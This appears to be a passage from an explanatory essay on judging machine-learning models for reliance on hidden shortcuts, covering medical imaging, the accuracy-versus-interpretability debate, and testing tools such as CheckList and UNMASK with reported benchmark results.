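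Some patterns that help a model classify images are invisible to people. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people could see no difference, but a trained network assigned each one to a different class. They then labelled each photograph with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the new training set was full of mistakes. A second network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. It must have learned from the invisible alterations, so similar patterns must also help to predict the class of unaltered photographs.

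Anyone who insisted on visible reasons would reject a network that uses patterns people can't see, even if it worked well on ordinary photographs. That would be a mistake if the team only needed to sort such photographs, but it could be the right decision for a security system, because an attacker could fool the network by making tiny changes to an image.

In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which doctors cannot do. The networks could also do this with images from other hospitals, and with images so degraded that people could hardly recognise them as X-rays. The researchers could not explain this by differences in body size or disease.

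A diagnostic model that used information about race could repeat past inequalities in care, so a team would have good reason to reject it. But such a model would probably pass a plausibility check, because the information isn't confined to one region of the image and a heat map might look sensible. The finding shows only that a diagnostic model could use race, not that any particular one does. Comparing a model's errors across racial groups would be more informative than looking at its heat maps.

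### Whether validated accuracy is enough

These examples help explain why some philosophers would judge medical models by their results alone. In 2019, Alex John London argued that medicine has always used treatments that work for unknown reasons. In Grote's summary of the argument, medical knowledge is too incomplete for causal explanations to be a reliable test, and machine learning finds associations rather than causes. On this view, doctors should therefore assess a model as they would a new drug, preferably in a randomised trial that measures what happens to patients.

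London's position gives little support to choosing a model by its held-out score, although it is sometimes presented as a defence of accuracy over explanation, because a score on images from the original hospital is not a trial. A trial of the two X-ray models at the new hospitals would have shown that the one relying on marks did badly there, without anyone having to explain why.

Grote objects that trial results for a model may not carry over as well as those for a drug, since a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the photographs unusable. Grote also worries that judging a model only by its average results leaves doctors with little to do but defer to it, with no way of knowing when it is wrong about a particular patient.

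Rudin argues the opposite, that developers should build readable models from the start for high-stakes uses such as criminal justice. In one of Rudin's examples, a readable model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, the complex commercial system that American courts use. This is harder to argue for medical images, where neural networks have produced the largest recent advances. Grote thinks very simple models may not be feasible there and prefers networks with some readable parts. One such network for breast scans compares parts of a new image with typical examples and is nearly as accurate as the best models.

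In *Shaking up the dogma*, a draft paper, Grote and Buchholz argue that much of this disagreement disappears once people say exactly where and why they will use a model. A real trade-off between accuracy and readability exists only when no available model offers both and neither clearly matters more. The three-rule model for reoffending offers both. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is unreadable, but researchers can treat its predictions as hypotheses and check them in the laboratory, so accuracy clearly matters more. Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that the trade-off exists in general.

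This fits the X-ray example, where the choice depended on who marks the films at the new hospitals. It is less helpful to a company that sells one model to hundreds of hospitals and can't describe them all. London's trial would also be hard to arrange for every site. Rudin's approach at least lets each hospital read the model and check it for conflicts with local knowledge, if someone can build a readable model that is accurate enough.

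### Turning a suspicion into a test

Whichever position a team takes, it can treat an expert's objection as a hypothesis about the model. For the X-ray model that may rely on a mark in the corner, the procedure would be:

1. Name the feature precisely enough for someone else to find it. "A mark in the top corner" is testable, but "something outside the lungs" isn't.
2. Write down beforehand what should happen if the model relies on the feature. Covering the mark should lower its estimated probability of disease, and adding a mark to an unmarked film should raise it. The rival model's estimates should barely change.
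3. Make those changes, and also cover a patch of the same size elsewhere. An edited film looks unlike the training images, which might disturb the model for that reason alone.
4. Collect labelled films on which the mark is absent or has nothing to do with the diagnosis. Editing can show that the model uses the mark, but the team needs these films to measure how much accuracy it loses when the mark is no help.
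5. Score both models again on the new films, and combine the results with the original scores according to how common each kind of film will be in deployment.

The procedure also makes weak objections useful. When the jumpy judge in the earlier example objected, the chance that the feature would fail was only 15%, just below the one-in-six threshold for overruling the score. Suppose the team has a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the feature will fail. A result that confirms the suspicion raises the chance of failure to just over 60%, so the team should switch models. A result that contradicts it lowers the chance to about 2%. If the judge was wrong, the team will usually have run an extra test rather than deployed a worse model.

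### Tests written from knowledge of the task

A person can contribute prior knowledge without seeing any explanation of the model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models by their behaviour. It gives users a table with a row for each ability a model might need, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and a column for each of three types of test.

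A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. To test negation, a user might write "I didn't love the food" and let the software substitute other negations, verbs and nouns to make hundreds of similar sentences. Google's commercial model for classifying opinions as positive or negative failed 76.4% of the tests in one such set. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer. When the testers replaced one place name with another in messages to airlines, Google's model failed 20.8% of the time. A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make it more positive, but the model failed 34.6% of these tests.

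Invariance and directional tests only compare a model's answers before and after a change to the input, so a team can run them on unlabelled text from deployment.

The results for BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, show how such tests can help people choose between models. Both models classified pairs of questions from the website Quora by whether they meant the same thing. Their accuracies on the ordinary test were 91.1% and 91.3%, which gave almost no reason to prefer either. The table gives their failure rates on some of the CheckList tests.

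| What the model should recognise | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| "Before 10pm" and "after 10pm" make two questions different | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| "Is" and "used to be" make two questions different | 61.8% | 96.8% |
| Adding "not" makes two questions different | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Synonyms leave the meaning the same | 22.8% | 39.2% |
| Rephrasing a question leaves the meaning the same | 69.0% | 25.0% |

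Which model is better depends on what users ask. If the failure rates held for real questions, each 1% of pairs that depended on "before" and "after" would give RoBERTa an extra 0.64 points of accuracy, and each 1% that depended on "used to be" would give BERT an extra 0.35. Either effect is larger than the original gap of 0.2 points. The test sentences are simple and artificial, though, so a team should check the failure rates on a sample of its own questions.

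Ribeiro and colleagues also tested CheckList with users. The team behind a commercial opinion classifier found new faults it could act on, although it had already tested the model extensively and customers were using it. In a second study, language-processing practitioners who had CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as those without it. This is good evidence that a structured list helps people use what they know. But finding more faults doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice of model, because some faults affect very few real cases and rival models may have the same faults.

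### Letting a program propose the suspicions

CheckList depends on someone thinking of the right test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step and then checks whether the model uses each suspected shortcut.

The main experiment uses pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of "never" in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as short code that returns true or false, so a program can search the data for it. The program keeps a pattern only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. For example, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears.

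That association shows that the data contain a possible shortcut, but the classifier may not use it. The program therefore looks at pairs that contain the pattern but have a different label, and checks whether the classifier still chooses the associated label unusually often. If so, a language model rewrites some of the examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checks the result. The effect of each edit is

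Δp = P(associated label | edited text) − P(associated label | original text).

If the probability of "contradiction" falls from 0.80 to 0.65 after the edit, Δp is −0.15. The program counts a shortcut as confirmed if the average fall is large enough and unlikely to be due to chance.

The tests confirmed nine of the ten suspected shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The only pattern that neither model used was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. Rejecting either model just because its training data contained that pattern would have been a mistake.

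A model that avoids more shortcuts in one task may not be the better choice for another. On a separate test where shared words are misleading, RoBERTa was right 74.5% of the time and BERT about 52.4%. In classifying toxic comments, however, RoBERTa's accuracy on the worst-served group was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested 13 patterns in film reviews, mostly words associated with praise or criticism, and confirmed none. They consider this correct, because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. But the edits had to preserve the opinion, so a rewrite could replace one word of praise with another, and a model that relied entirely on such words might still give the same answer. The result shows that removing a particular word had little effect, but not that the model understands reviews.

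The edits were fairly reliable, with 94 of 100 keeping the correct label in one audit. But an edit can change more than the intended pattern, and the program often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect may exaggerate the importance of any one of them. UNMASK can also only find shortcuts that can be written as simple true-or-false rules, so it would miss a general difference in style.

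### Outside test sets can share the shortcut

A team might hope to avoid all this by testing its models on a dataset someone else collected. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether this works for models that answer questions by selecting a phrase from a passage. They took five popular models trained on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and trained others themselves. They ranked the models by accuracy on five outside datasets, and separately by how much each relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question.

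To measure how much each model relied on the shortcut, they divided the ordinary SQuAD validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, then calculated how much the model's accuracy fell from the first group to the second. This test requires no new data, but the suspicion must be specific enough to sort the questions.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on a fraction (1 + τ) / 2 of the pairs.

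| Dataset used to rank the models | τ with the ranking by average shortcut reliance | Pairs in agreement, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, the ordinary held-out score | 0.70 | 85% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% |

Testing on NaturalQuestions was therefore little better than chance at identifying the model less dependent on these shortcuts, and much worse than using the ordinary score. TriviaQA did better than either, with a τ above 0.8. Even when the overall correlation was good, the top-ranked model could be a bad choice. Choosing the top-scoring model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could give a team a model whose average reliance on shortcuts was 23% higher.

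Štefánik and colleagues trained a new model on each outside dataset to see whether the datasets contained the same shortcuts. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on the SQuAD shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. A dataset from another source can therefore still reward the same shortcuts. *Think Twice* (2023) found that some methods meant to remove shortcuts raised a model's accuracy on outside datasets without making it rely less on the shortcuts.

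TriviaQA complicates the explanation, because it was the best dataset for exposing reliance on shortcuts and one of the worst for training a model to avoid them. A team can't tell how good a test set is just from whether it contains the shortcut. The study also covers only a small group of models and five already known shortcuts, so a model that ranked well may rely on other shortcuts. But the results support looking for cases where the suspected feature fails, instead of assuming that any outside dataset will contain enough of them.

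### What inspection still adds

Inspecting the models adds little to the choice between them when a team can compare them on plenty of labelled cases from deployment and the labels measure what the team cares about. Inspection might still show how to improve the chosen model.

Inspection is more useful for deciding what to test. Someone writing a CheckList for horse photographs would probably include unusual breeds, poor light and horses without riders. Few people would think to test the source tag until a heat map highlighted it.

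A doctor who sees which feature a model uses may know which cases to test it on. For the model that detects chest drains, those are patients who haven't been treated yet. The most direct test of the asthma pattern would have meant sending high-risk patients home, so the 1990s team had to rely on its doctors' judgement.

To measure what inspecting explanations adds, researchers could give two groups of experts the same models, time and testing budget, but show explanations to only one group. If that group confirmed more serious flaws, or chose models that did better in deployment, the explanations would have been worth the time spent reading them.
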